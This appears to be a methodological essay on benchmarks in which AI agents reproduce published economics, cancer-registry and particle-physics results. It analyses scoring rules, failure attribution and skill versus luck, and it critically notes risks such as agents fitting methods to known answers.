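In all three cases the study attributes the error to the paper, which is right because the paper should have included the detail. But Claude Code also did worse than another agent that had exactly the same information. These are separate findings, and a scheme that assigns one cause to each mismatch can record only one of them.

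Reproducing the F-statistic seems to be a matter of skill. Economists often estimate a causal effect with an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. The F-statistic, which has several versions, helps show whether the instrument is strong enough. The original analysis used a Stata command, ivreg2, that reports the Kleibergen-Paap version, which allows for observations that are unequally noisy or related to each other. The Python package reports a different statistic by default. An agent could infer which version the table contains from how economists work in Stata, and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode rebuilt that version by hand.

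Guessing the party code correctly looks more like luck. Background knowledge might even have hurt. The agent that guessed 100 may have known more about such data than the one that guessed 200, since 100 is the code for Democrats in Voteview, a standard database of votes in the US Congress. But if the data include politicians' names or states, an agent could check which code belongs to which party in a few minutes, and that would be skill too.

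An agent choosing at random between two options would get all three cases right one time in eight, and Kohler and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the three cases are weak evidence that one agent is generally better at filling gaps. Even the reproductions with the right choice got only a B each time, so something else in the tables still differed.

Repeating the task would help to separate skill from luck. An agent that chooses 200 in half of its runs is guessing. An agent that chooses 200 in all ten runs is very unlikely to be choosing at random, but it might have a habit that happens to suit this dataset. Swapping the two codes throughout the data and running the agent again would test for this. An agent that checks the data would switch to 100, while one with a fixed habit would still choose 200, which would now be wrong. The comments in the scripts also provide evidence,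 because the instructions ask agents to record their assumptions there.

Supplying the missing detail shows how much a wrong guess lowered an agent's score. In an invented example, one agent matches 60% of a paper's coefficients and another matches 80%. Once both are given the party code, they match 78% and 80%. The first agent's guess therefore accounted for 18 points of the 20-point gap, and the agents are almost equally good at the rest of the analysis. If the first agent had stayed at 60%, the omission would still be a fault in the paper, but it would not explain the low score.

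Kohler and colleagues removed details from the descriptions of ten papers, but they did not supply missing details one at a time. They replaced each structured description with looser, ordinary prose that omitted the separate specification for each column. Grades for whole papers fell by about a third of a grade on average, which is within the range they saw when repeating a run. This average could easily hide a large effect on the few numbers that depend on a particular detail.

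The agents' different guesses also affect the count of original errors. A strong agent often fills a gap correctly, so no mismatch appears, while a weaker agent with the same paper produces a mismatch that is attributed to the paper. Kohler and colleagues point this out. The number of original errors is therefore a poor measure of how well social scientists describe their methods, because it would fall if the agents improved and the papers stayed the same.

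### Stable grades and unstable coefficients

In the repeated runs mentioned earlier, more than 80% of tables stayed within one grade, although 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors. Both can be true because a table's grade is an average over its coefficients. The table with seven perfect numbers and three with the wrong sign gets a grade only one step below a perfect table, so three of ten coefficients can change sign between runs and the table still counts as stable.

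The coefficients vary widely. By the calculation above, an agent that lost a random half of the data would exceed the 1.96 limit only about 5% of the time. When a quarter of the pairs exceed it, the agent is often doing a substantially different analysis on the second attempt or reporting the result in different units.

Some of these changes probably come from different guesses about the same detail missing from the paper, and others from ordinary mistakes that occur in one run but not the next. One could separate them by checking whether the unstable coefficients are concentrated in tables where the paper leaves something out. If they are, a clearer description should make the agents more consistent. Until someone checks, a single run is weak evidence about any particular coefficient, even for an agent whose overall grades hardly change between runs.

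### Errors in the published numbers

Kohler and colleagues could mostly trust their reference results because people had already reproduced them. Few papers have had such a check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) tried to automate this check for 4,452 packages of code and data from five leading economics journals. Their workflow reran the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%.

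A discrepancy is a difference between a recalculated result and a finding published in the article or its online appendix. The 78% is a share of articles, with no minimum size given for the difference, so a wrong digit in an appendix table may count as much as a reversed conclusion.

A discrepancy in 78% of articles is compatible with the vast majority of published numbers being right, because each article contains so many numbers. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' study have an average of 296 numbers in their tables. If each number independently had a 0.5% chance of failing to match, about 77% of papers with that many numbers would contain at least one mismatch. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true error rate per number could be higher.

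Human checks of individual claims have had more favourable results. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports that researchers reproduced more than 85% of the published claims in 110 articles. This rate is probably higher than average because the articles came from journals that require authors to share data and code.

Serious errors are also much rarer than flagged issues. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a check that *The Economist* and the firm Refine made of 100 papers accepted by top economics journals. AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Many of the other issues concerned interpretation, so they differ in kind from Schwartz and colleagues' discrepancies.

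Some of those discrepancies may be the workflow's own mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check whether the workflow has understood the original code, so they presumably don't blame every mismatch on the original authors. They are still improving the workflow, and its calculations for appendices are less complete than those for the articles. Old software is another possible cause, since some packages date from 2000. Because the workflow has the code, it avoids most specification gaps, but someone still has to find out why a flagged article's numbers differ.

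Rerunning the code can also miss errors, because it reproduces any bug along with the result. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier report on the 110 articles, Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024) found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages, even though over 85% of the results were fully reproducible. Such errors can affect grades in a benchmark like Kohler and colleagues'. Suppose a paper describes a sample of adults, but a bug in the code lets teenagers in. An agent that follows the description correctly will get a different coefficient and a lower grade. The attribution step might then reveal that the paper contradicts the code, but this would not change the grade.

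Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles for sensitivity, and in 963 of them they could change a reported estimate by more than 100% by removing a single unit from the data. Some of these estimates may have been close to zero, where a change of 100% is small in absolute terms. But if an estimate depends this heavily on one unit, an agent could get an E because of a single unstated exclusion.

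An agent's number may differ from the published one because it is more accurate. For 1,324 articles, the workflow found a way to improve a calculation mathematically, for example by replacing an approximation with an exact formula. In 308 of them, the change made the calculation more than ten times as fast or improved its performance by a similar factor, and often made it more accurate too. An agent that used such a formula in a reproduction benchmark could lose marks for the more accurate result.

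## Cancer statistics rebuilt without the original data and software

Cancer registries keep changing after a paper comes out, unlike the fixed data packages in the social-science study. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) built SEER-Repro, a benchmark based on 20 papers that use SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results). SEER is a US National Cancer Institute programme that records cancer cases in selected parts of the country and publishes a new release every year.

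An agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold, reproduced 1,694 of the papers' 2,190 claims, or 77.4%. It came close on 76 (3.5%) and failed on 420 (19.2%). Liu and colleagues examined each failure and attributed only 48 failures to the agent.

### How the benchmark counts a success

A language model extracted 901 findings from the papers and split them into claims that could each pass or fail. For instance, "1,524 of 3,223 cases, or 47%" became three claims. For each finding, the agent received the published result, the full text of the paper, 39 data tables, and 40 manuals and other documents. It wrote its own database queries and Python code, then a report.

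An LLM judge read the report, picked out the agent's numbers and decided whether the method was valid for the claim. An ordinary program then compared the numbers. A result within 5% of the published one counts as reproduced, and one within 10% as close. The program also allows for rounding, so a printed rate of 0.4 matches anything from 0.35 to 0.45. This allowance would have prevented the rounding problem in the Abacus task. For claims without a number, such as which group had the faster rise, the judge decides whether the agent's conclusion matches the published one.

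The score is lower when counted by whole findings or papers. The agent reproduced every claim in 579 of the 901 findings (64%), but it did not reproduce every claim in any paper, so it would score zero under CORE-Bench's rule that all answers must be right. It came closest on a study of bone sarcoma, with 187 of 188 claims, and did worst on a study of cervical cancer, with 64 of 120.

The task was easier than the social-science task in one respect, because the agent could see the published values. Liu and colleagues told it to use them only as a check and not to choose a method because it gave the right number. But if a paper leaves a definition open, an agent can try two versions and keep the one that matches, which the agents in the social-science study could not do. The judge would probably miss this, since it saw the agent's report but not the full log of what else the agent had tried.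 The 77.4% may therefore be higher than an agent would score without the published values, and fewer failures may appear to come from gaps in the papers.

### Registry data that changed after publication

All 20 papers can be studied with SEER 9, a group of nine registries that includes Detroit. The National Cancer Institute dropped Detroit from its new databases in April 2022, so an older study repeated with a current release lacks data from one of the nine. Liu and colleagues used a supplementary database that keeps Detroit and covers 1975 to 2018. They left out papers that need the larger groups SEER 13 and SEER 18, which are difficult to rebuild from current releases because the records don't identify the exact registry.

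Even this database differs from the data the original researchers used. Three of the papers use data starting in 1973, which the National Cancer Institute's *SEER 1973-2001 Public-Use Data* still covered. In 2021 the institute removed about 10,000 borderline tumours, almost all of them ovarian, because they no longer met the reporting rules. The benchmark's data also lack some fields on radiation treatment, so the agent could not calculate the share of patients who had it. Registries also keep adding cases that doctors and hospitals report late, as CDC's *Interpreting Incidence Data* explains, so the count for a given year can change after a paper has used it.

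The missing years don't seem to have lowered the agent's score much overall. It reproduced 76% of the claims in the three papers whose data start in 1973, about the same as its average. It also reproduced 76% of the claims in the six papers published before 2010, compared with 78% in the seven published since 2018. That difference would probably be larger if gradual revisions were the main obstacle, but the papers vary so much in subject that this is weak evidence.

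### Population estimates and trends

A cancer rate also needs a denominator, the number of people who could have got the disease. Researchers usually adjust for age, so that a region with many old people doesn't look unhealthy for that reason alone. If age group *i* has *c<sub>i</sub>* cases among *n<sub>i</sub>* people and makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of a fixed standard population, the rate per 100,000 people is

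$$R = 100{,}000 \times \sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

The values of *n<sub>i</sub>* are estimates, and statisticians revise them. The National Cancer Institute warns that rates from the supplementary database that includes Detroit will differ from those originally published, although the tumour records are the same. In one recent revision, it lowered the estimates for people aged 18 to 27 and for those aged 75 and over by about 3%. That change may not affect the years in these papers, but it gives an idea of how large revisions can be. According to *End of Decade Corrections*, corrections after the 2010 census were small for the whole country but larger for states and counties. SEER 9 consists of particular states and counties.

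Liu and colleagues gave the agent current population estimates and told it not to look for older ones, because the difference was "well within tolerance". This is reasonable for a single rate. If the population estimate falls by 3%, the rate rises by 3.1% and still passes.

Trends are much more sensitive than yearly rates to changes in the population estimates. One of the papers reports that the incidence of colorectal cancer fell by 0.92% a year between 1975 and 2010, so a fall of 0.87% to 0.97% is within the tolerance. Suppose that the new population estimates match the old ones in 1975 but gradually drift to 4% below them by 2010. Every yearly rate is within 4.2% of the old one and would pass. But the annual fall shrinks to 0.80%, 13% smaller than the published figure, so the claim fails outright.

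Most of the agent's numerical failures were not near misses, however. It reproduced 57.6% of the 1,695 numerical claims to within 1% and 76.6% to within 5%, but widening the tolerance to 10% adds only 4.5 percentage points. Small revisions could explain many of the results that were off by 1% to 5%, but they are a less likely explanation for the 320 that still failed at 10%, except where the claim is about a trend.

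### What Joinpoint computes

Cancer researchers often calculate trends with Joinpoint, a program from the National Cancer Institute that estimates whether and when a trend changed. It fits a chain of connected straight lines, usually to the logarithms of the yearly rates. The points where the lines meet are the *joinpoints*. With joinpoints at the years τ<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub> and so on, the model for the rate *r* in year *t* is

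$$\ln r_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \sum_k \delta_k \max(0,\, t-\tau_k) + \text{error}$$

where δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the change in slope at joinpoint *k*. A segment with slope *m* has an annual percent change of 100(*e<sup>m</sup>* − 1), so a slope of 0.03 means a rise of about 3.05% a year.

Adding joinpoints never worsens the fit, so the program needs a test for whether another one is justified. The National Cancer Institute's *Permutation Test Details* describes the usual method. The program fits a simpler model and a more complex one, then divides the simpler model's sum of squared errors by the complex model's. It shuffles the simpler model's errors among the years, adds them back to that model's fitted line and calculates the ratio again. It repeats this many times and accepts the more complex model if the new ratios are seldom at least as large as the original.

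The agent did not have Joinpoint, so it wrote its own segmented regression in Python. A substitute can differ from Joinpoint in how it chooses the number of joinpoints, which years it allows joinpoints in, how it weights the rates and how it draws the shuffles. The R-universe documentation for an R package that runs Joinpoint lists six methods for choosing the number of joinpoints and a default of 4,499 shuffles. With 4,499 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.003, so two correct programs can disagree about a borderline case.

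Adding or removing one joinpoint can change every number in the result. For example, an invented rate might rise by 4% a year from 1990 to 2000 and then stay level until 2010, apart from some random noise. A program that finds the joinpoint reports a rise of 4% a year, a joinpoint in 2000 and a change of 0% a year after that. A program that doesn't find it reports a rise of about 2% a year throughout. If the second program's result were the published one, all three of the first program's results would count as failures, although both programs had the same data.

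The official program can also produce disagreements like this. The National Cancer Institute gives an example in which the classification of diseases changed between 1998 and 1999. Joinpoint's standard model shows no change in the trend. Another model, which allows for a sudden jump when the classification changes, estimates a rise of 0.50% a year until 2009 and a fall of 1.19% a year afterward.

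Results can also depend on the software version. In 2003, the National Cancer Institute twice modified Joinpoint's test of whether a segment's trend differs from zero. One p-value, for deaths from brain cancer among white men, rose from 0.04970 to 0.05265, so a published trend was no longer significant.

*Future trends in incidence and long-term survival of metastatic cancer* (Hudock, Mani and colleagues, 2023), one of the benchmark's papers, shows how many steps a substitute may have to match. Hudock and colleagues forecast rates up to 2040, joined the forecasts to the SEER data, and ran Joinpoint on the combined series, using the version that allows for jumps and at most three joinpoints. A difference in the forecasts could therefore move the joinpoints. The agent reproduced 54.2% of this paper's claims. The maximum of three also matters, because the National Cancer Institute allows up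 to five for series of this length in its own progress report. An agent that used five here would be at fault, since the paper states the maximum. If the paper had not stated it, the choice of five would reflect a specification gap.

### The causes of the 420 failures

Liu and colleagues classified the failures with a language model and then reviewed its diagnoses.

| Cause | Failures | Share of failures |
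|---|---|---|
| Data issues | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent errors | 48 | 11.4% |
| Insufficiently specified analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Approximation of unavailable software | 28 | 6.7% |
| Unresolved | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected grading errors | 20 | 4.8% |

Under the classifier's instructions, a value outside tolerance "is not automatically an agent error". To blame the agent, the classifier has to find a mistake, such as using the wrong age groups or denominator, or leaving out a result the agent could have calculated. If the method was defensible and the difference could come from a different data release or a small number of cases, the classifier can call the result a valid alternative estimate.

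The classifier may call a target underspecified only if a hidden choice specific to the paper prevents a unique reproduction, "not merely because the agent chose poorly". For example, a target is underspecified if the paper compares "younger" with "older" patients and never gives the age limit. A choice isn't hidden if the manuals settle it, so if a paper uses a cancer stage that it doesn't define but a SEER manual does, an agent that gets the stage wrong has made an error. The social-science study's rule would have excused this agent if its choice was reasonable.

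Liu and colleagues' "data issues" category includes both missing fields and changes between data releases. No agent can calculate a treatment rate without treatment data, but an agent can usually still calculate a result from a changed release, though the change may move that result outside the tolerance. The classifier's instructions have no category for unavailable software, so the 28 failures listed under that cause must come from a later regrouping of the classifier's labels.

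### Three scores from the same results

The score depends on which claims one includes.

| Claims included | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,694 / 2,190 | 77.4% |
| All except data issues | 1,694 / 1,939 | 87.4% |
| Reproduced claims, close claims and agent errors | 1,694 / 1,818 | 93.2% |

The 77.4% score estimates the share of published results this agent will recover when given these data and a SEER paper. A user may not care whose fault the rest are. It is also the only one of the three scores that doesn't depend on the failure labels.

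The 87.4% probably overstates how well the agent does when the data are adequate, because the classifier labelled only failures. If a changed release moves one result by 4% and another by 12%, the first counts as a success and the second is excluded as a data issue. It would be fairer to identify the claims the data cannot support before the agent starts, and exclude them whether or not the agent succeeds.

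The 93.2% score comes closest to measuring the agent's own reliability. It excludes every failure that was unexplained or attributed to something other than the agent. It still counts the 76 close claims against the agent, although nobody classified their causes. Counting them as successes would raise the score to 97.4%.

This last way of scoring depends heavily on the labels. Relabeling ten other failures as agent errors would lower the 93.2% by about half a point. In the social-science audit, reviewers could not confirm about a third of the labels. If a third of the 372 failures not attributed to the agent were really its fault, the score would fall to 87.2%. That assumption is pessimistic, since a failure can be mislabeled without being the agent's fault, but the published results don't rule it out.

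### Who assigned the labels

Liu and colleagues don't name the model that classified the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol did the reproductions and several other judging tasks in the study, so it may have classified its own failures.

They report reviewing the diagnoses against saved evidence, but do not say who did this, how many of the 420 they checked or how many labels they changed. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten cases in depth, but those came from the study's separate tests of alternative analyses.

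The classifier, whichever model it was, had only the grader's records and the agent's report. Liu and colleagues had asked the agent to end its report with its best explanation for any mismatch, and had suggested causes such as coding, the age standard and registry coverage. An agent that wrongly but confidently attributes its mismatch to the data therefore supplies much of the evidence for excusing the mismatch. The instructions excuse missing data only when the report is correct that they are missing, but the classifier could not query the database to check.

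A small blind check of the 93.2% figure would be very useful. Two people who know SEER could classify a random 100 of the 420 failures without seeing the agent's explanation or the model's label. The figure would look sound if they attributed 12 to the agent, which is roughly the published share, but not if they attributed 35.

### What a better agent could have done

Agents in this benchmark could not download population files or access older SEER releases. A researcher outside the benchmark might be able to get more of the data. The National Cancer Institute's list of data changes shows that its standard research databases have included treatment data since 2023, and some users can keep access to earlier releases. "Data issue" therefore often means that the benchmark lacked the data, not that nobody could reproduce the result.

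The benchmark's copy may have lacked some data that the original contained. The National Cancer Institute lists 5,530,535 tumours in the November 2020 release of SEER 9, while the benchmark's case table has 5,075,266 rows, about 8% fewer. Liu and colleagues may have left out some kinds of tumour on purpose, such as benign ones, but an agent could not then match the results of a paper that counted them.

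In other cases the agent may have overlooked usable data. The 39 tables have 713 columns, and 34 contain ready-made statistics that can sometimes replace a calculation from individual cases. A better agent might find a usable field under an unfamiliar name. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the same agent might have found one on a second attempt. An easy test would be to give the 251 claims to several other agents. A single valid calculation from the supplied tables would show that the data were adequate for that claim. Failure by all the agents would be weaker evidence that the data were inadequate, since they could all overlook the same thing.

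Finding the right data was also part of the original problem, and people had already done much of it. Liu and colleagues chose the population tables and manuals by hand, and note that what is missing often becomes clear only when someone works through an analysis step by step. The 77.4% doesn't show whether an agent could have assembled this collection itself.

A better substitute for Joinpoint seems more feasible. The National Cancer Institute describes the permutation test clearly enough for a good programmer to implement it, and the agent had the standard Python packages for statistics. *JoinpointR 2.0 is here!!!* describes an existing R substitute, but it chooses the number of joinpoints by another criterion, so its results would not necessarily match those of papers that used the permutation test. Even the official program needs the right settings and version to match published results.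 The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* cover why a user's trends differ from the published ones and how to replicate old results with a newer version.

Running the official program on the agent's yearly rates, with the paper's settings, would show how many of the 28 software failures the substitute really caused. If the program reproduces the published trend, the rates were good enough and the substitute caused the failure. If it doesn't, the problem probably lies in the data or the agent's rates, or the paper leaves out a setting.

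## Collider searches rebuilt with public software

Someone outside CERN who wants to reproduce a search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider near Geneva, has to replace much more software than the agent in the cancer study, which had to replace one official program. The teams that run the detectors rarely publish their full analysis code, and their best simulation software is usually available only to members. *Collider-Bench*, which Faroughy and colleagues released in May 2026, tests how well agents can reproduce these searches using published papers and open software. This material does not determine a unique answer, so an agent has to make reasonable choices.

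### What a search counts

The LHC collides beams of protons inside large detectors, one of which is CMS. The record of one collision, called an *event*, lists the particles the detector recognised, with their energies and directions. Some particles escape undetected, but physicists can infer them when the momentum of everything else, measured at right angles to the beams, does not add up to zero. They call this imbalance *missing transverse momentum*.

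A search starts from a theory that predicts a new particle. Physicists write rules, such as "at least one energetic photon and a lot of missing momentum", to select events in which the particle might have appeared, then sort them into bins. Suppose known physics should put 12 events in a bin and a new particle of a given mass would add 20. If the detector records 13, the theory is probably wrong, at least for that mass. If it records 33, the particle may exist.

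The benchmark covers only the *signal yield*, the 20. CMS calculated the published yields by simulating the hypothetical particle, so the reference result is the output of one computer model and the agent tries to match it with another. This requires no real collision data. *Collider-Bench* therefore covers only part of a physicist's job, as *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) points out, but that part can be scored automatically.

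### From a theory to selected events

The simulation has several stages, each with its own program. MadGraph generates the collisions in which the new particles appear. Pythia then simulates how the quarks and gluons from each collision radiate more quarks and gluons (a *parton shower*) and combine into particles that can reach the detector. Each energetic quark or gluon produces a narrow spray of particles called a *jet*.

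The next stage simulates the detector. CMS's full simulation follows every particle through the detector, which takes a lot of computing. Outsiders usually use Delphes, which is much faster because it replaces most of that simulation with approximate formulas for how well the detector measures each kind of particle.

Finally, the agent's own code applies the paper's selection rules and counts the events left in each bin. Many rules are easy to translate into code. For example, one of the papers requires each event to have a photon in the central part of the detector with a transverse momentum above 100 GeV (a unit physicists use for energy, momentum and mass), and the photon must not point along the missing momentum or directly away from it. Matching what CMS counts as a photon is harder, because that depends on how the real detector responds.

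### What outsiders lack

Physicists often reuse a published search to test a theory that the search's authors did not consider. This is called *recasting*. Before trusting a recast, they check that their software can reproduce yields from the original paper. The benchmark's tasks are essentially this check.

*Reinterpretation of LHC Results for New Physics* (Abdallah, AbdusSalam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed what the LHC experiments publish for this purpose. It found that most papers describe their selection rules clearly, but data on how often the detector recognises a given particle often came out long after the search paper, and sometimes only as a picture. Many searches supplied generator settings and *cut-flow tables*, which list how many simulated events survive each selection rule in turn, but the content varied widely even within one working group. A cut-flow table would help a lot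 with attribution because it shows the step at which an agent's simulation starts to diverge from the original.

Abdallah and colleagues also asked each experiment to publish detector efficiencies, along with a measure of how well outsiders can use them to reproduce the expected signal. This measure would approximate the toolchain difference for that search. Without it, a yield that is 20% too low could be due to either Delphes or the agent.

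### Ten tasks from four papers

The ten main tasks come from four CMS searches for supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner. Four tasks use *Search for supersymmetry in events with at least one photon* (2017). They pair each of two hypothetical signals, T5Wg and T6gg, with each of two regions, one for events with high total transverse momentum (high H<sub>T</sub>) and one for events with low (low H<sub>T</sub>). Two tasks come from another photon search, three from a search for the partner of the top quark, and one from a search in events with two leptons (here electrons or muons).

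In one task, the LHC produces pairs of gluinos, the partners of gluons, each with a mass of 1,750 GeV, nearly 1,900 times that of a proton. The agent gets the paper and a file with four empty bins, and must fill in the number of selected events for each. According to *ColliderBench* (2026), the public description of the dataset by Faroughy and colleagues, the task files also include CMS's published efficiency maps, which fill one of the gaps that Abdallah and colleagues described.

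Six agents tried each task three times. Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and DeepSeek-V4 in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Each run had 128 processor cores and a limit of two and a half hours. When the time ran out, the file's contents counted as the submission.

Most agents stopped long before the time limit. Opus 4.7 took 40 minutes and cost about $14 per run on average, while GPT-5.5 took 34 minutes and cost about $11. The limit still mattered in some runs, and the tool manual may not have helped. It tells agents to wait for their analysis script to finish because the script has a four-hour timeout, but that is longer than the time allowed for the whole run.

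### How simulated events become a yield

The expected number of signal events in bin *k* is

$$\hat{y}_k \simeq \mathcal{L}\,\sigma\,\beta\,(A\epsilon)_k$$

Here 𝓛 is the *integrated luminosity*, which measures how much collision data CMS recorded. The *cross section* σ measures how often the LHC produces the new particles, and the *branching fraction* β is the share of them that decay in the relevant way. The *acceptance times efficiency* (*Aε*)<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of simulated events that pass the selection and land in bin *k*.

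The example task has a luminosity of 35.9 inverse femtobarns. The other values here are invented. If the cross section is 4 femtobarns, the LHC would have produced 35.9 × 4 ≈ 144 gluino pairs. If half of them decay in the relevant way, 72 remain. If the agent simulates 100,000 such events and 20,000 of them fall in the first bin, the yield for that bin is 72 × 0.2 = 14.4.

Chance should contribute little to the error if the agent simulates enough events. The random error in a bin is about 0.7% with 20,000 events and 20% with 25.

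The luminosity, cross section and branching fraction multiply every bin by the same factor. An agent that uses a branching fraction of 1 instead of 0.5 doubles the whole prediction but leaves the relative sizes of the bins unchanged. Using the approximate cross section from MadGraph when CMS used a more precise calculation also rescales every bin equally. Errors in the selection rules can change the relative sizes of the bins as well as the total.

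### Measuring the distance from the published yields

The main score is the *relative L<sup>2</sup> distance* between the agent's yields ŷ and the published yields *y*\*:

$$d(\hat{y},y^*) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k(\hat{y}_k-y_k^*)^2}{\sum_k (y_k^*)^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 0. Measuring errors in the total and the shape separately can show what went wrong. The normalisation error can be written as the relative difference |*Ŷ* − *Y*\*| / *Y*\*, where *Ŷ* and *Y*\* are the predicted and published totals. The shape distance applies the formula for *d* after dividing each set of yields by its own total, so only the share of events in each bin counts.

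In an invented search, the published yields are 50, 30 and 20. One agent predicts 25, 15 and 10, so its errors are also 25, 15 and 10. The square root of the sum of their squares is 30.8. The same calculation on the published yields gives 61.6, so the agent's distance is 30.8/61.6 = 0.50. Another agent predicts 40, 30 and 30. Its errors are 10, 0 and 10, so its distance is 14.1/61.6 ≈ 0.23.

| Prediction | Full distance | Normalisation error | Shape distance |
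|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 15, 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

The second prediction scores better, but the first may be closer to a correct analysis. Doubling the first makes it perfect, so the agent may have gotten only one factor wrong. Rescaling can't correct the second, because its events are in the wrong bins.

The distance also penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. If the shape is perfect, a total ten times too high scores 9 and one ten times too low scores 0.9. An empty submission scores 1, so an agent with a distance above 1 would have done better to submit nothing.

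### Results from May 2026

GPT-5.5 had the lowest average distance on six tasks and Opus 4.7 on the other four. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each agent's runs.

| Task | Opus 4.7, full | Opus 4.7, shape | GPT-5.5, full | GPT-5.5, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TChiWZ (two leptons) | 0.19 ± 0.12 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| T5Wg (photon) | 0.51 ± 0.38 | 0.12 ± 0.17 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
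| TChiWg (photon) | 0.49 ± 0.39 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| T5Wg, high H<sub>T</sub> | 1.43 ± 1.25 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.24 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| T5Wg, low H<sub>T</sub> | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.26 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| T6gg, high H<sub>T</sub> | 0.64 ± 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.63 | 0.58 ± 0.37 | 0.37 ± 0.60 |
| T6gg, low H<sub>T</sub> | 11.3 ± 5.0 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.47 | 0.08 ± 0.10 |
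| T2bW (top partner) | 0.28 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.45 | 0.68 ± 0.44 |
| T2tt (top partner) | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.05 |
| T2tt, compressed | 0.50 ± 0.40 | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.20 |

Averaging over tasks would be misleading because the distance has no upper limit. Opus 4.7 averages 1.65 over the ten tasks and GPT-5.5 averages 0.47, but Opus 4.7's average falls to 0.58 without the low-H<sub>T</sub> T6gg task. Haiku 4.5's distance on the high-H<sub>T</sub> T6gg task is 1,117 ± 1,918 over three runs, which is possible only if one run had a distance of about 3,300 and the other two had tiny distances by comparison.

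The averages can also hide runs in which an agent gets a task almost exactly right. On high-H<sub>T</sub> T6gg, Opus 4.7 has a shape distance of 0.38 ± 0.63. By the same arithmetic, two of the three runs must have been close to 0 and the third about 1.1. GPT-5.5's runs split the same way. All these runs used the same paper and software, so neither can explain the difference between a near-perfect shape and a useless one. The agent either made a mistake in one run or filled a gap in the paper differently.

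### Right shape, wrong total

On high-H<sub>T</sub> T5Wg, Opus 4.7 has a full distance of 1.43 but a shape distance of 0.07. The agent put nearly the right share of events in every bin, so the error must come from a factor that scales all the bins about equally. Given the average and spread, the worst of the three runs had a distance between 2.15 and 2.87, so it predicted roughly three to four times the correct number of events.

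Delphes is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because it was the same in every run and the runs differed a lot. Judging from the agents' logs, the causes were probably more ordinary mistakes. Faroughy and colleagues found that several runs mishandled the program that calculates cross sections. Some used the wrong process or mass, some mixed incompatible conventions, and some calculated the right rate but never applied it to the final yields. Most of these are agent errors, although a paper that doesn't specify which cross section it used could cause a similar mismatch.

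However, a good shape doesn't prove that the selection is right. Forgetting a rule that removes a third of the events in every bin would make the total too high but leave the shape unchanged.

Something like this may have happened on low-H<sub>T</sub> T6gg, where Opus 4.7 predicted about 12 times too many events on average and at least six times too many in every run. If the high-H<sub>T</sub> task, which involves the same kind of signal, also uses the same particle masses, an inflated cross section, the most obvious explanation, should have raised the totals on both tasks. But no run on the high-H<sub>T</sub> task can have been too high by much more than a factor of two.

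Misplaced events would fit the results better. Suppose 95 of 100 signal events belong in the high region and 5 in the low one, but an agent omits something from its transverse momentum sum, which moves 57 events from the high region to the low one. The low region then has 62 events instead of 5, a distance of about 11.4 if the shape is right, and the high region has 38 instead of 95, a distance of 0.60. Opus 4.7's averages were 11.3 and 0.64. The event counts are invented to show that this explanation is possible, and confirming it would require the logs.

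On the T5Wg task from the other photon search, DeepSeek-V4 erred in the opposite direction. Its shape distance was 0.19 but its full distance was 0.99, so it predicted only about 1% of the published total. The instructions may be part of the cause. They call for yields that match the amount of data CMS recorded, but their list of required files describes the bin values as "predicted relative signal bin contents". An agent that took this phrase literally would submit fractions adding up to 1, and if the published total were about 100 events, its full distance would be 0.99. Faroughy and colleagues don't mention this as a cause, and the output file calls for event counts, so a careful agent could have worked out what to do. This is still worth checking, because an ambiguity in the benchmark's instructions is a specification gap that doesn't come from any CMS paper.

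For other results, the shape is the main problem. Opus 4.7's full and shape distances on T2tt are 0.42 and 0.40. The two distances are equal when the total is exactly right, so Opus 4.7 probably had a total that was close but put events in the wrong bins. GPT-5.5 has a similar full distance of 0.46 but a shape distance of 0.27, so its total was probably off as well.

### Tasks that ask only for the shape

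Faroughy and colleagues made a second set of tasks with the same papers, signals and bins, but asked only for the share of events in each bin, so the agents no longer had to work out a cross section.

The shape-only tasks test whether effort spent on the cross section leads agents to neglect the selection, which the shape distances in the table cannot show. If it did, an agent's shape would improve once the cross section no longer mattered. Shapes did not improve much, and agents' errors on the shape-only tasks closely tracked their shape errors on the full tasks, especially for the best agents. Getting the total right therefore seems to be a largely separate problem from getting the shape right.

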